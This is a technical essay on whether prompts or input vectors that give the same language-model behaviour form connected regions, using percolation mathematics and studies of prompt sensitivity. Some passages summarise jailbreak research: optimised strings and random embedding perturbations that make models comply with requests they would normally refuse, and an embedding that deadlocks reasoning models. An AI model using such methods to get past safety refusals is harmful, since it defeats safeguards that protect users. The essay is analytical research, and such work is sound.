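Adversarial inputs show that training does not remove all rapid changes in output between similar inputs. The hypothesis can still hold if these changes are confined to a few sensitive directions, like the ones that Fawzi and colleagues identified. Lines to adversarial inputs would then run partly along these directions, which would be consistent with the higher barriers on those lines.

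### The same calculation for strings of tokens

Token strings already form a network of separate points, each with a definite set of neighbours, so text does not need the division into cubes. In the 1990s, Reidys, Stadler and Schuster studied such a network in *Generic Properties of Combinatory Maps* to understand RNA. An RNA molecule is a string written in four chemical letters that folds into a shape, and many strings fold into the same shape, much as many prompts get the same answer. A neutral network is a set of strings that share a shape and are linked by single-letter changes.

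Reidys and colleagues modelled these networks with random graphs and found that they spread across the whole space of strings when the fraction of neighbours with the same shape exceeds a threshold. The same mathematics applies to prompts if we use a vocabulary of V tokens instead of the four letters and fix the length at n. For now, each step can only replace one token with another.

Each of the n tokens has V − 1 possible replacements, so a prompt has n(V − 1) neighbours. With n = 20 and V = 100,000, this is 1,999,980, or about 2 million. Suppose that a fraction p of all prompts have the behaviour, scattered at random. As in the continuous case, a large cluster can form when each member has more than one matching neighbour on average:

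p > 1/(n(V − 1)) ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷.

This means that a behaviour produced by one random prompt in 2 million would be enough.

A large cluster can still leave some members outside. A member is isolated if none of its neighbours has the behaviour, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(n(V − 1)). There are Vⁿ prompts, of which a fraction p are members, so the expected number of isolated members is

p × Vⁿ × (1 − p)^(n(V − 1)) = p × [V(1 − p)^(V − 1)]ⁿ.

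For long prompts, this number is huge if the quantity in square brackets is above 1 and close to zero if it is below 1. Setting that quantity equal to 1 gives the second threshold:

p = 1 − V^(−1/(V − 1)) ≈ (ln V)/V ≈ 1.15 × 10⁻⁴.

Greenbury, Schaper and colleagues (2015) give both formulas for genetic sequences in *Genetic correlations greatly increase mutational robustness*. The second is exact only as the strings become infinitely long. Prompts are closer to the opposite extreme, with a modest length and a very large vocabulary. Sivakoff (2010) analysed that case in *Emergence of a Giant Component in Random Site Subgraphs*, and his theorems give slightly different thresholds.

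For the large cluster, Sivakoff's threshold is 1/((n − 1)V), or 5.3 × 10⁻⁷. The n − 1 arises because all the prompts that differ only in, say, their third token are already neighbours of one another. After a step that changes the third token, only changes at the other 19 positions lead to new prompts. (In the extreme case of one-token prompts, every prompt is a neighbour of every other, so every region is connected however rare the behaviour is.)

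For the last isolated members, he gets (1 − 1/n)(ln V)/V, or 1.09 × 10⁻⁴. This is a little lower than before because the expected number also contains a factor of p, which the long-string formula can ignore. Sivakoff also proves that, with a probability that approaches one as V grows, the region is connected exactly when it has no isolated members. Small separate clusters of two or three prompts disappear earlier. The theorems describe what happens as V tends to infinity, so the numbers for 100,000 tokens are approximate:

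| Fraction of prompts with the behaviour | Matching neighbours per member | Region, if scattered at random |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ | About 1 or fewer | Small clusters only |
| 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 to 112 | One giant cluster, with small clusters and isolated prompts outside it |
| 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.09 × 10⁻⁴ | 112 to 219 | One giant cluster and isolated prompts |
| Above 1.09 × 10⁻⁴ | More than 219 | One piece |

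One example of a real behaviour is the model's most likely next token. Every prompt has one such token, so the fractions for all 100,000 tokens add up to 1 and the average is 10⁻⁵. At that fraction, a member has about 20 matching neighbours, which puts an average token in the second row. Nearly the whole region would be connected, with only about two members in a billion isolated. But there are 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens and 10⁹⁵ of them would be members, so roughly 2 × 10⁸⁶ prompts would still be isolated.

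Coarser behaviours are more likely to form connected regions. If a model refused 1% of all token strings and those strings were scattered at random, their density would be far above every threshold. At the other extreme, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible exact answers of 100 tokens, far more than there are 20-token prompts. Most of these answers therefore have no 20-token prompt that produces them, so their regions are empty.

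### Behaviours are not scattered at random

A language model's behaviour depends on the prompt's meaning, so prompts that share a behaviour are not a random sample of strings. Replacing one word of a question often doesn't change the answer. A prompt should therefore share its behaviour with many more of its neighbours, the prompts that differ from it by one word, than the behaviour's frequency among all strings would suggest.

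RNA has the same kind of correlation. Greenbury and colleagues compared three biological models, one for RNA and two for proteins, with random maps that kept the number of strings for each shape. Neighbours in the biological models shared a shape far more often than chance would predict, by several orders of magnitude for rare shapes. Large clusters formed in these models even for shapes that were much too rare to form them in the random maps. This supports the claim by Vrabel and colleagues that positive correlation helps, at least with forming large clusters.

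However, it did not make the regions connected. Most shapes still had several separate pieces, even when the fraction of matching neighbours was above the threshold at which a random map would have only one. Schaper, Johnston and Louis (2011), in *Epistasis can lead to fragmented neutral spaces and contingency in evolution*, traced this in RNA to the way the letters pair up. Bonds between pairs of letters hold a folded molecule together, and six pairs can bond: GC, CG, AU, UA, GU and UG. Single changes can turn GC into GU and then into AU, or CG into UG and then into UA. But no series of single changes leads from the first group to the second without breaking the bond.

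Each bond therefore splits the strings in two, so a shape with b bonds typically has at least 2ᵇ pieces, often of similar size. Schaper and colleagues checked every string of length 15 and found 431 shapes, not counting the unfolded strand, with 12,526 pieces in total. The shapes had 29 pieces on average, and one had 216. When they also allowed both letters of a pair to change at once, the number of pieces fell sharply, and one giant piece dominated most of the common shapes.

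A similar dependence between tokens would split a region of prompts. Suppose a model outputs "yes" exactly when the first and last tokens of a 20-token prompt are the same. One prompt in 100,000 meets this condition, the same frequency as the average next token above. Substitutions at any of the 18 tokens in between, which are 90% of all substitutions, preserve the behaviour. But no chain of single substitutions within the region can change the first token, because changing it alone would break the match. The region is therefore split into 100,000 pieces of equal size. If the same number of prompts were chosen at random, almost all of them would be in one connected piece.

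Allowing two substitutions at once would join these pieces. Allowing insertions and deletions would also join them, but only by cutting the prompt down to a single token, swapping it, and building a new prompt around it. It is not known whether ordinary prompts contain many such dependencies. Matching brackets, grammatical agreement and names that occur twice are plausible examples, although the kind of mismatch that would break a bond in RNA may have little effect on a language model's behaviour.

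A region can stay connected even when the map has structure. *Neutral Networks of Sequence to Shape Maps* (Jin, Qin and Reidys, 2007) constructs a family of non-random maps and proves that the strings with a given shape include connected networks that extend across the whole space. Whether a behaviour's region is connected therefore depends on which edits are harmless and whether they can be combined, as well as on how frequent the behaviour is and what fraction of edits are harmless.

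### Paths that nobody can find or read

Even where a chain of prompts exists, finding it may be impractical. Testing every neighbour of a single 20-token prompt takes about 2 million runs of the model. For a behaviour just above the first threshold, that search would find only one or two matches, and these might not lead towards the target prompt.

Computer scientists face a milder version of this problem in optimisation, where many candidate solutions can have the same score. Marmion, Dhaenens and colleagues (2011), in *The Road to VEGAS*, call a connected set of these solutions a neutral network too. They ran searches on strings of 64 bits, each of which has only 64 neighbours. In preliminary runs, a random walk that could move between equally good strings needed as many as 27,950 evaluations to converge. Their method stores every equally good string it has found and concentrates on those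 with the most promising neighbours. For prompts, any realistic number of evaluations would leave most of the neighbourhood unexplored.

The chain may also consist almost entirely of nonsense, because the calculation includes all 10¹⁰⁰ strings and very few of them are readable. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that only 100 tokens were acceptable at each position. There would then be 10⁴⁰ readable prompts, each with 1,980 readable neighbours. A large cluster could form only if the behaviour occurred in at least about 1 in 2,000 readable prompts, and isolated members would remain until it occurred in about 4.5% of them. Real text is more restrictive, because the acceptable tokens at one position depend on all the others. A region could therefore be connected through gibberish but split into many separate pieces if every step had to be a sentence that someone might write.

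## Are the regions connected when a language model is fed continuous vectors?

If an experimenter feeds vectors directly into a language model instead of choosing tokens from its vocabulary, the input can vary continuously, as an image can. The model's layers are continuous functions, so a small enough change to the vectors makes only a small change to the output probabilities. The straight line between the vectors of two prompts of equal length is therefore a valid path, along which the probabilities change without jumps.

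Continuity does not make a behaviour region connected, though. It only guarantees that the probability of "yes" changes without jumps along a path. Even if the probability is 95% at both ends, it can fall to 5% in between. For the region to be connected, any two inputs in it must be joined by a path along which the behaviour stays the same within the tolerance δ, and nothing in the architecture ensures that such a path exists.

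The text a model writes does not vary continuously with its input vectors. If the model always picks the most likely token, its choice changes wherever another token becomes the most likely. The chosen token is then added to the input, so the rest of the answer may change as well.

### Blending two words

Marro and colleagues tested how models respond to vectors between two words. They used six models (Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B, Phi-3 Medium, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B) and left the weights unchanged. In one set of questions, they replaced the name of a fruit with the blend

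e(α) = (1 − α) e_apples + α e_bananas

and moved α from 0 to 1. When they asked Llama 3 whether the blend was red, the answer moved smoothly from "yes" to "no". When they asked whether it was a fruit, the answer was "yes" all the way along. They also asked the models to repeat the word, to check that the blend did not happen to match some third token. The only likely replies were related to apples or bananas.

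The same path of vectors can therefore lie inside one behaviour region and cross the edge of another. The two questions are different inputs, because the words around the blend differ, but the question about redness is enough to show this. Its path stays in the region for "answers yes or no" and leaves the region for "answers yes".

A path between two regions can also cross a third. When the prompt asked for the most common colour of a blend of apples and bananas, several models answered "green" partway between "red" and "yellow". Marro and colleagues conclude that these models represent a fruit between apples and bananas that is neither red nor yellow. A simpler explanation may be that blending the inputs averages the models' answers. If a model gave apples a 60% chance of red and 40% of green, and bananas a 60% chance of yellow and 40% of green, the average would be 30% red, 30% yellow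 and 40% green. Green would then be the most likely answer halfway, even if the model represented no intermediate fruit.

Averaging does not explain everything. In a larger test, Marro and colleagues took 50 pairs of words and asked about four properties for each pair: one that both things have, one that neither has, and one unique to each. They computed the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at 40 steps along each line. They could use only the cases in which the two words split into the same number of tokens, about 59% of the total. In 21% of these, the probability of "yes" or "no" went at least five percentage points outside the range set by the two ends. The figure was 10% for Gemma 2 and 32% for Llama 3.

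An excursion can occur without a barrier. If the probability of "yes" rises from 80% to 90% and falls back, that counts as an excursion, although the path has only moved deeper into the region. The 21% also includes all four kinds of property, but only questions about properties that both things have or both lack have the same answer at each end. The other half of the questions start in one region and end in another, so they cannot test whether either region is connected.

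### Changing how long a word lasts

Marro and colleagues also varied a quantity they call duration, which ordinary text keeps fixed. In a transformer's attention step, each position receives a weighted average of vectors from the tokens so far. If token k contributes the vector v_k with weight w_k, they multiply that weight by a duration d_k:

y = Σ w_k d_k v_k / Σ w_k d_k

Setting every d_k to 1 gives the ordinary model. A token with a duration of 0.5 counts half as much, and the tokens after it move half a position closer.

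One prompt contained the word "apple" four times and asked how many fruits it mentioned. As the four words became shorter, Llama 3's most likely answer went from 4 to 3, 2 and 1. If the model treated text purely as a series of whole tokens, the answer would have stayed at 4. Across 200 similar counting tasks, the models gave an average of about 2.9 different answers per task instead of one, ranging from 1.85 for Mistral to 3.6 for Llama 2. Shortening the steps in 200 how-to guides had a similar effect on the number of steps the models reported.

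The path therefore starts in the region for "4" and crosses into the regions for smaller numbers.

But varying duration also allows continuous paths between prompts of different lengths, which embedding space lacks. Shrinking the durations of two tokens in a seven-token prompt to zero would gradually remove their influence on the others and close the gaps they leave, so the prompt would change continuously into a five-token prompt. Marro and colleagues shortened words only to a tenth of their normal duration, so they did not test complete deletion.

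### Many vectors for the same text

A direct test of connectivity starts with two inputs that produce the same behaviour, and research on text compression supplies such pairs. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) froze a language model, placed one vector at the start of its input and trained that vector until the model reproduced a chosen text. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector of 4,096 numbers could encode passages of up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99% of the tokens correct. Here, the behaviour region for a text is the set of all vectors that make the model reproduce it.

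For each of several 64-token passages, Kuratov and colleagues trained vectors from different random starting points until the model could reproduce the passage perfectly from each one. Vectors for the same passage were often about as far apart in direction as vectors for different passages. They then took 32 vectors for one passage and measured accuracy along the straight lines between all 496 pairs. In every case they examined, the model made errors somewhere along the line. They concluded that the vectors do not form a continuous basin, but their evidence only rules out straight-line connections. Separately trained networks also perform worse along the straight line between their weights, yet Garipov and colleagues found that a path with a bend could connect them without that loss in performance.

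Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, applied the same remedy to text. Their input is one trained vector followed by many copies of a second, and the model predicts the whole text in a single pass. They trained vectors for the same text from different random starts, and then looked for a curve between two solutions p₁ and p₂:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²p₁ + 2t(1 − t)π + t²p₂

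Only the control point π is adjustable. Rearranging the formula shows what it does:

φ(t) = (1 − t)p₁ + tp₂ + 2t(1 − t)[π − (p₁ + p₂)/2]

The first two terms give the straight line. The last term adds a detour in one fixed direction, which grows towards the middle and then shrinks again. This detour is similar to the faint pattern that let the image paths avoid their barriers. The search repeatedly picks a random point on the curve and adjusts π to lower the loss there.

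Mezentsev and Oseledets report that the solutions for a text are not unique but form "connected and local regions" in embedding space. They searched for curves that bypass loss barriers in text-only models, and their result agrees with the image experiments. However, the search minimises the average loss along the curve, whereas a barrier is the highest loss. A curve with a loss of 1 along 1% of its length and zero elsewhere has an average of only 0.01, so a claim of connectivity also requires checking the highest loss. Nor does the result show that the 32 vectors in the earlier study are connected, because in that study the model generated the text one token at a time.

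That difference affects the tolerance. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) examined vectors that scored about 99% when the model saw the correct preceding text before each prediction. When Llama-3.1-8B had to continue from its own output, accuracy fell to 0.4%, because the errors were concentrated on the first two tokens and threw off everything after them. A path could therefore score 99% at every point without the model ever writing the text. Single-pass generation avoids this problem because no prediction depends on an earlier one.

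Tarasov and colleagues trained their vectors to reproduce the first token of a text perfectly, then the first two, and so on. Any vector that reproduces the first 1,000 tokens also reproduces the first 100, so the region of vectors that reproduce the text can shrink but not grow as the text gets longer. They mapped a two-dimensional slice of this region for one 1,000-token text and found that the area of near-perfect reconstruction shrank markedly. A region can break apart as it shrinks, so a connected region for a short text does not guarantee one for a longer text.

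Starting from the same point but using different learning rates, Tarasov and colleagues reached equally good vectors that were far apart and nearly at right angles to one another. They infer that the set of solutions is wide and high-dimensional, although each training run follows a path with only 30 to 100 important directions. These distant solutions could lie in one winding region or in many separate ones, and only a path search can distinguish the two cases.

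### The gap between vectors and tokens

All of these trained vectors lie outside the vocabulary. Real tokens are sparse in embedding space. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 128,256 of them in 4,096 dimensions. If the token embeddings lay on a smooth surface, a path could follow it and stay close to real language.

*Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests whether such a surface exists. A manifold is a shape that looks flat close up and has the same number of dimensions everywhere, like the surface of a ball. On a manifold of dimension D, the number of evenly spread points within a small distance r of a given point grows roughly as r^D, so plotting the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r gives a straight line with slope D. Robinson, Dey and Chiang made this plot for the tokens of GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B and looked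 for significant changes in slope.

Around the token "#" in GPT-2, the slope was steady at about 53. But all four models had tokens where the slope changed enough for the test to reject a smooth manifold. Robinson and colleagues then tested for a looser structure, a fibre bundle, in which the slope may fall as r grows but not rise. GPT-2, Llemma and Mistral failed that test too. The tests cannot distinguish a true break in the surface from a very sharp bend, but either would make the surface unreliable for choosing a path.

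Robinson and colleagues expect prompts that contain these irregular tokens to produce less stable answers. The finding does not show that behaviour regions are disconnected, because a model also accepts vectors away from the token surface. A shape can also be connected without being a manifold, as a figure of eight is. But without an obvious smooth surface to confine a path to, there is no simple way to define a continuous path that stays close to language.

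The simplest way to turn a path of vectors into text is to replace each vector with the nearest token, but the nearest token may not be near at all. As a rough illustration, suppose the V tokens pointed in random directions in d dimensions. The cosine of the angle between a new vector and its best match would be about

√(2 ln V / d) = √(2 × 11.8 / 4,096) ≈ 0.076.

This corresponds to an angle of about 86 degrees. If all the vectors had the same length, the nearest token would be only about 4% closer than a typical one. Real embeddings cluster more than this, but there is no particular reason to expect a trained vector to fall in a cluster.

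For compressed texts, rounding must nearly always fail. If Llama-3.1-8B always picks the most likely next token, its 128,256 single-token prompts can produce at most 128,256 different texts. But Kuratov and colleagues found that a single vector could encode up to 792 tokens of random words, and there are vastly more than 128,256 such texts. Nearly all of these texts therefore have a behaviour region that contains trained vectors but no single-token prompt.

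Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, trained a vector that made reasoning models keep generating text until they reached a length limit. They then measured the loss along the line between two such vectors from separate training runs. The loss was low at both ends and fairly stable near them. When they replaced every point on the line with its nearest token, the loss was high along the whole line, including at the ends.

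Zhang and colleagues infer that the two vectors lie in a connected low-loss region. But two separate low-loss regions would also produce low loss around each vector, so that observation is better evidence of tolerance to small changes than of a connection.

They also tried to widen this tolerance by adding random noise during training. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, training still converged when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 in each coordinate, ten times the spread of coordinates in the model's embeddings. In 4,096 dimensions, this noise has a typical length of 0.2 × √4,096 ≈ 13, compared with about 1.3 for a token embedding. Rounding to the nearest token still destroyed the behaviour. Perhaps that token was further away than the noise reached, or rounding moved the vector in one of the few directions the model is sensitive to. Training can also reduce the relative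 effect of noise by making the vector longer, which would take it further from every token.

Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, found that small random changes to the vectors of a prompt made of real tokens could alter the behaviour of six open-weight models. This suggests that many directions lead out of a behaviour region near ordinary prompts. Such a region may be thin in places, but it can still be connected.

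### A test between ordinary prompts

Nobody seems to have published a search for a low-barrier path between the embeddings of two ordinary prompts. Such a search could be modelled on the image experiments.

The endpoints could be "Which city is the capital of France?" and "Which city hosted the 1900 Olympics?", since a model should answer "Paris" to both. The experimenter would pad them to the same length and keep any surrounding instructions fixed. The choice of padding determines which words blend with which, and therefore which straight line is tested. A good sample would also include paraphrases and pairs that differ by one word, to test whether the barrier grows with the difference in meaning.

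The loss would be minus the logarithm of the probability of "Paris", and the tolerance, δ, would be set in advance. For example, a δ of 0.1 requires a probability of at least 90%. Both prompts would have to meet this standard before the search begins. Otherwise, the results would mix high loss at the endpoints with barriers between them, as some of the averages for photographs did.

The search could follow the procedure for images, which moves the worst blend sideways until its loss is low and then checks the two new segments. A ten-token prompt in Llama-3.1-8B has 40,960 numbers to adjust. The compression experiments suggest that this is more than enough to force a one-word answer, since 4,096 numbers can be enough to make a model output over a thousand tokens. Finding a low-loss midpoint would therefore be weak evidence on its own that the regions are connected.

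Several controls would make a successful path more informative:

- **A region with a known gap.** The experimenter adds a penalty to the loss that exceeds δ in a band halfway between the endpoints. Every path has to cross the band, so a program that still reports success must be stepping over barriers between its checkpoints.
- **A change of question.** At points along the path, the experimenter adds a request for the capital of Japan. If the model still answers "Paris", the vectors are forcing that word regardless of the question. Tarasov and colleagues give a reason to expect this kind of problem: placing a compressed vector before a task lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions and nearly wiped out performance when the model had to write its answer, even with the original text present.
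- **A limit on distance.** The experimenter repeats the search but keeps every vector as close to its nearest token as the blends on the straight line are. If a path exists only without this limit, the connection runs through inputs that are even less like text.
- **An untrained model.** The experimenter runs the same search on a network with random weights, after adjusting the endpoints to produce a common output. This would show how much of the connectivity comes from training.

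If the search succeeded on all 300 pairs drawn at random, the experimenter could be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than 1% of pairs. The experimenter could restart each failed search from several curves and report the lowest barrier found, which is an upper limit on the barrier of the best path.

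## Are the regions connected when only real text is allowed?

When only real text is allowed, the input space is a graph whose nodes are prompts and whose edges are single-token edits. Nobody seems to have published a search of this graph for behaviour-preserving paths between ordinary prompts. The evidence comes instead from experiments that made small changes to prompts, counted harmless substitutions, or found prompts that look nothing alike but have similar effects.

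### A chain of edits

The two Paris questions from the proposed embedding test show how a chain can work. If each word, number and question mark is one token, four edits are enough:

| Edit | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Start | Which city is the capital of France? |
| Replace "is" | Which city hosted the capital of France? |
| Replace "capital" | Which city hosted the 1900 of France? |
| Replace "of" | Which city hosted the 1900 Olympics France? |
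| Delete "France" | Which city hosted the 1900 Olympics? |

A good model would probably answer "Paris" to every prompt in the sequence, but this would have to be tested. The model might take "hosted the capital" as a question about Vichy, the seat of the wartime government.

The order of the edits matters. If we delete "France" first, we get "Which city is the capital of?", and the model will probably ask which country we mean. This path has the same endpoints and the same four edits, but it leaves the region at its first step. One wrong token near the end can also take the path out of the region. If "1900" becomes "1904", the last answer is St. Louis.

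Each of the four edits has either been made or not, so the direct routes pass through only 2⁴ = 16 strings in total. With m independent edits, there are 2ᵐ strings and m! direct routes, one for each order of making the edits. These routes are the closest thing in text to a straight line. For m = 10, an experimenter could check all 1,024 strings and know for certain whether any direct route works.

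If none does, a longer route may still exist. We could add the second question to the first, one token at a time, until the prompt reads "Which city is the capital of France and hosted the 1900 Olympics?" and then delete the first question. This takes 11 edits instead of four, but the prompt always contains at least one complete question.

In a paraphrase graph, every node is a readable prompt, and an edge joins two prompts that ask the same thing in different words. "Name the capital of France" and "Which city is the French capital?" are neighbours in this graph, but at least six single-token edits apart in the edit graph. A paraphrase can therefore skip intermediate strings on which the model would behave differently.

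Paraphrasing cannot connect all the prompts that produce "Paris". No chain of strict paraphrases leads from a question about the capital of France to one about the host of the 1900 Olympics, because every step has to preserve the question. The paraphrase graph therefore splits the "Paris" region by meaning, while the edit graph may join the parts through odd hybrids of the two questions. Looser paraphrases would let the meaning drift along a long chain, so the number of parts depends on how strictly one judges paraphrases.

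### Small changes to ordinary prompts

Some of the smallest edits change only a prompt's layout. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues varied the separators, spacing, capitalization and list numbering in prompts for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They tested Llama 2, Falcon and GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old.

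They measured the effect of changing one such element at a time. When the model had to write the right answer exactly, 24% of the changes moved accuracy by at least five percentage points. When the right answer only had to be the most probable of the valid options, 11% did. Most neighbouring formats therefore performed about equally well, but some differed sharply. On one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%.

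One format change can be several token edits. Here it removes both colons from the question and from any worked examples in the prompt. Strings with only some of the colons removed lie between the two formats in the edit graph, but the rules that Sclar and colleagues used to generate formats exclude them. We therefore don't know whether accuracy jumped at one edit or rose over several.

Sclar and colleagues also asked whether accuracy keeps moving in the same direction over two successive format changes. For each of 24 tasks, they sampled 300 chains of three formats and tested each format on 250 questions. Accuracy rose twice or fell twice in 32.4% of the chains for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for the other tasks. If the three accuracies were in random order, this would happen 33.3% of the time, because two of the six possible orders rise twice or fall twice. They conclude that the space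 of formats is not smooth enough for a search that relies on small improvements.

This is weaker evidence about connectivity. If each format change independently raised or lowered accuracy with equal odds, half of the chains would be monotonic. The observed third suggests that neighbouring formats have unrelated accuracies, but about a third would also be monotonic if every format had the same true accuracy and sampling error decided the order. With 250 questions, that error can be about three points for each format, and most format changes shifted accuracy by less than five points.

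A chain can also be non-monotonic because the middle format is the best of the three, which creates no barrier. The path could leave the region only if performance dips at the middle format by more than the tolerance.

Accuracy is also an average over many questions. If a model scores 80% with each of two formats but fails on different questions, its answers could differ on up to 40% of them. Equal accuracy therefore does not show that two versions of a particular question are in the same behaviour region.

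### Fragile prompts with many neighbours

More detailed counts of neighbours come from optimised strings. A search program starts with an arbitrary prompt and uses gradients to guide token swaps until the model produces a chosen output. The resulting string usually looks like nonsense.

In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) made 20-token strings of this kind for Llama 2 and Vicuna, a chatbot built on Meta's Llama models. A string succeeded only if the model's output contained a chosen sentence word for word. Removing or replacing one token at random broke more than 70% of the successful strings (the paper's introduction says over 80% for removing one token), and changing two or more broke over 90%. Deleting all the punctuation broke 97%.

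Even strings this fragile can have many neighbours with the same behaviour, because the vocabulary is so large. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token string has 639,980 neighbours by substitution alone. If only a fifth of substitutions were harmless, about 128,000 of those neighbours would have the same behaviour. In the random model of the previous sections, a large cluster needs only slightly more than one such neighbour per string.

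Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, made ten-token strings to get Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, to continue with a chosen phrase, and kept 208 that worked. They deleted the tokens that weren't needed to produce the phrase, roughly one in five. Then they replaced each remaining token in turn with each of 10,000 common tokens and counted how many of these neighbouring strings produced exactly the same continuation.

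About 76% of the tokens had at least one harmless substitute. The mean number of substitutes was 303 out of 10,000, or 3%, but the median was only 15. Some tokens are fillers, which must be in the prompt but can be almost anything. Others are keywords whose few substitutes tend to be related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".

The deleted tokens may explain much of the difference between this 3% and the 20–30% of changes that left the Llama 2 and Vicuna strings working. If a fifth of the tokens in those strings were also unnecessary, random changes would often hit one of them.

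With about eight tokens left and 303 substitutes for each, an average string has roughly 2,400 harmless neighbours. That would be more than enough for a connected region if they were scattered at random, but Rakotonirina and colleagues found that the last token could almost never change without ruining the continuation. As with the rule that the first and last tokens had to match, the few edits needed to reach another part of the region may be forbidden even if most edits are harmless.

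In one of their examples, a natural prompt ending in "to" and a nonsense prompt ending in "they" both led the model to continue with "attack the body's own tissues." Any path between the two prompts has to change the last token at some point. Replacing "to" with "they" will probably fail in most contexts, so the path would need to go through one of the rare contexts where it works, or use insertions and deletions to avoid the direct swap.

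This obstacle may be smaller in chatbots because they usually add fixed markers after the user's text, so the user's last word does not have to lead grammatically into the answer.

### How far a working string extends

Changing a string's characters at random tests a larger neighbourhood. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) studied strings that made Llama 2 and Vicuna comply with requests they would normally refuse. Changing 10% of the characters in a string cut its success rate to below 1% for at least some kinds of edit. One changed letter can make the tokenizer split a word differently, so each character edit may amount to several token edits.

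To analyse a defence based on this fragility, Robey and colleagues made the simplifying assumption that a working string is k-unstable, meaning that it fails exactly when k or more of its characters change. Taken literally, this implies that, for a fixed request and string length, the strings that work are exactly those that differ from the original in fewer than k characters. These strings would form a connected region, because undoing the changes to any of them one at a time would lead back to the original through other strings that work.

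Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on the 7-billion-parameter versions of the same two models. The success rate did not drop suddenly to zero. For random character swaps on Llama 2, it followed the curve

success(k) ≈ 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

The curve falls from 21% after one change to 4% after six and levels off near 1.3%. Each extra change removes about 31% of what remains above that level, as if every character had the same independent chance of being essential. The 1.3% could come from distant strings that still work, but the model might also sometimes comply without help from the string, or the scoring might be wrong.

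The curve measures how sparse the working strings are at each distance, but it does not show whether they are connected. Random edits eventually change an essential character, whereas a path search can avoid changing it. Even a small success rate leaves many working strings to search, because ten positions in a 100-character string can be chosen in 17 trillion ways, before counting the possible replacements.

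### Different prompts with nearly the same effect

A region can also contain prompts that have almost nothing in common. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) took 100 ordinary instructions, generated 100 answers to each with Vicuna, and searched for another prompt that made those answers as likely as possible. The best prompts, which they call evil twins, were often garbled.

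They measured similarity by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average difference between the log probabilities that the two prompts give to the original prompt's answers. For "Describe the star formation process", the garbled twin had a divergence of 4.4. They also showed GPT-4 the answers and asked it to guess the prompt. Its guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", had a divergence of 16.3. Over a 100-token answer, these divergences would make each token on average about 4% less likely under the twin and 15% less likely under the guess than under the original. With a tolerance between 4.4 and 16.3, the garbled twin would count as similar to the original, but GPT-4's readable guess would not.

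This does not mean that nonsense works better than a good paraphrase. GPT-4 never saw the original instruction, so its guess could have had a slightly different meaning. The optimiser also had an advantage, because it minimised the same quantity that Melamed and colleagues measured.

Twins are evidence that a region is wide, but they don't show that it is connected. The most successful searches started from GPT-4's guess and changed one token at a time, so a record of such a search is a chain of single-token edits from that readable guess to the twin. If the divergence never rose above its starting value, the guess and the twin would be connected at that tolerance. A separate path would still have to link them to the original instruction, which has a divergence of zero.

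Melamed and colleagues also gave the twins they had made with Vicuna-7B to 13 other models, including the larger Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 judged over half of the answers to be faithful for every model except Claude 3 Haiku, where 36% were. The twins therefore did not work only because of Vicuna's particular weights. However, Melamed and colleagues found that random token replacements hurt the twins more than they hurt ordinary prompts.

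This transfer also involves a change of tokenisation, because GPT-4 and Vicuna use different vocabularies and split the same twin into different tokens. A string also has many possible tokenisations within one model. "Capital" could be one token or "cap" and "ital", and a seven-letter word has 2⁶ = 64 possible splits if every fragment is in the vocabulary. The tokenizer normally produces only one of them, but an experimenter can supply the others.

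These alternative tokenizations are different nodes in token space, even though a person would see the same text. If a model responds to them similarly, they make a behaviour region much larger. But they might not be neighbours, because going from "capital" to "cap" plus "ital" takes a replacement and an insertion, and the text after the first edit contains a different word.

Robey and colleagues provide indirect evidence that models can still follow ordinary prompts when the text is split into unusual tokens. Their defence changes random characters throughout the prompt, which often breaks familiar words into unfamiliar tokens, yet performance on four standard benchmarks fell only modestly. Cherepanova and Zou list retokenisation, which splits the same text into different tokens, among the simple defences against nonsense strings. This defence is useful only if the model can still follow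 ordinary prompts afterwards. An ordinary sentence contains many clues to its meaning, so it may depend less on its exact tokens than an optimised string does.

### Accuracy against distance in meaning

Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (*SAGE*, 2026) studied larger prompt rewrites on a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.1. They used three automatic methods to improve the instructions for three tasks: translating financial formulas into code (Formula), labelling items in financial text (FiNER), and operating common apps (AppWorld). They then checked whether instructions with similar meanings had similar accuracy.

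To measure distance in meaning, they used a separate OpenAI model that turns a whole prompt into one vector. (This is not the embedding space of the previous section, where each token has its own vector.) They grouped pairs of prompts by the distance d between their vectors and calculated the semivariogram

γ(d) = ½ × average of (aᵢ − aⱼ)²,

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the accuracies of the two prompts. If similar prompts perform alike, γ is small at short distances and rises until distance no longer matters. Zhu and colleagues fitted a curve to this rise:

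γ(d) = c₀ + c₁(1 − e^(−d/r)).

Here c₀ is the variation that remains at almost zero distance, including measurement noise, and c₁ is the part that depends on distance. Leaving out c₀, the model's correlation between two accuracies is e^(−d/r), so the range r determines how quickly similarity decreases with distance. The last column below gives the typical difference between unrelated prompts, √(2(c₀ + c₁)).

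| Task | Prompts | Range r | Correlation at d = 0.1 | Correlation at d = 0.3 | Typical difference, unrelated prompts |
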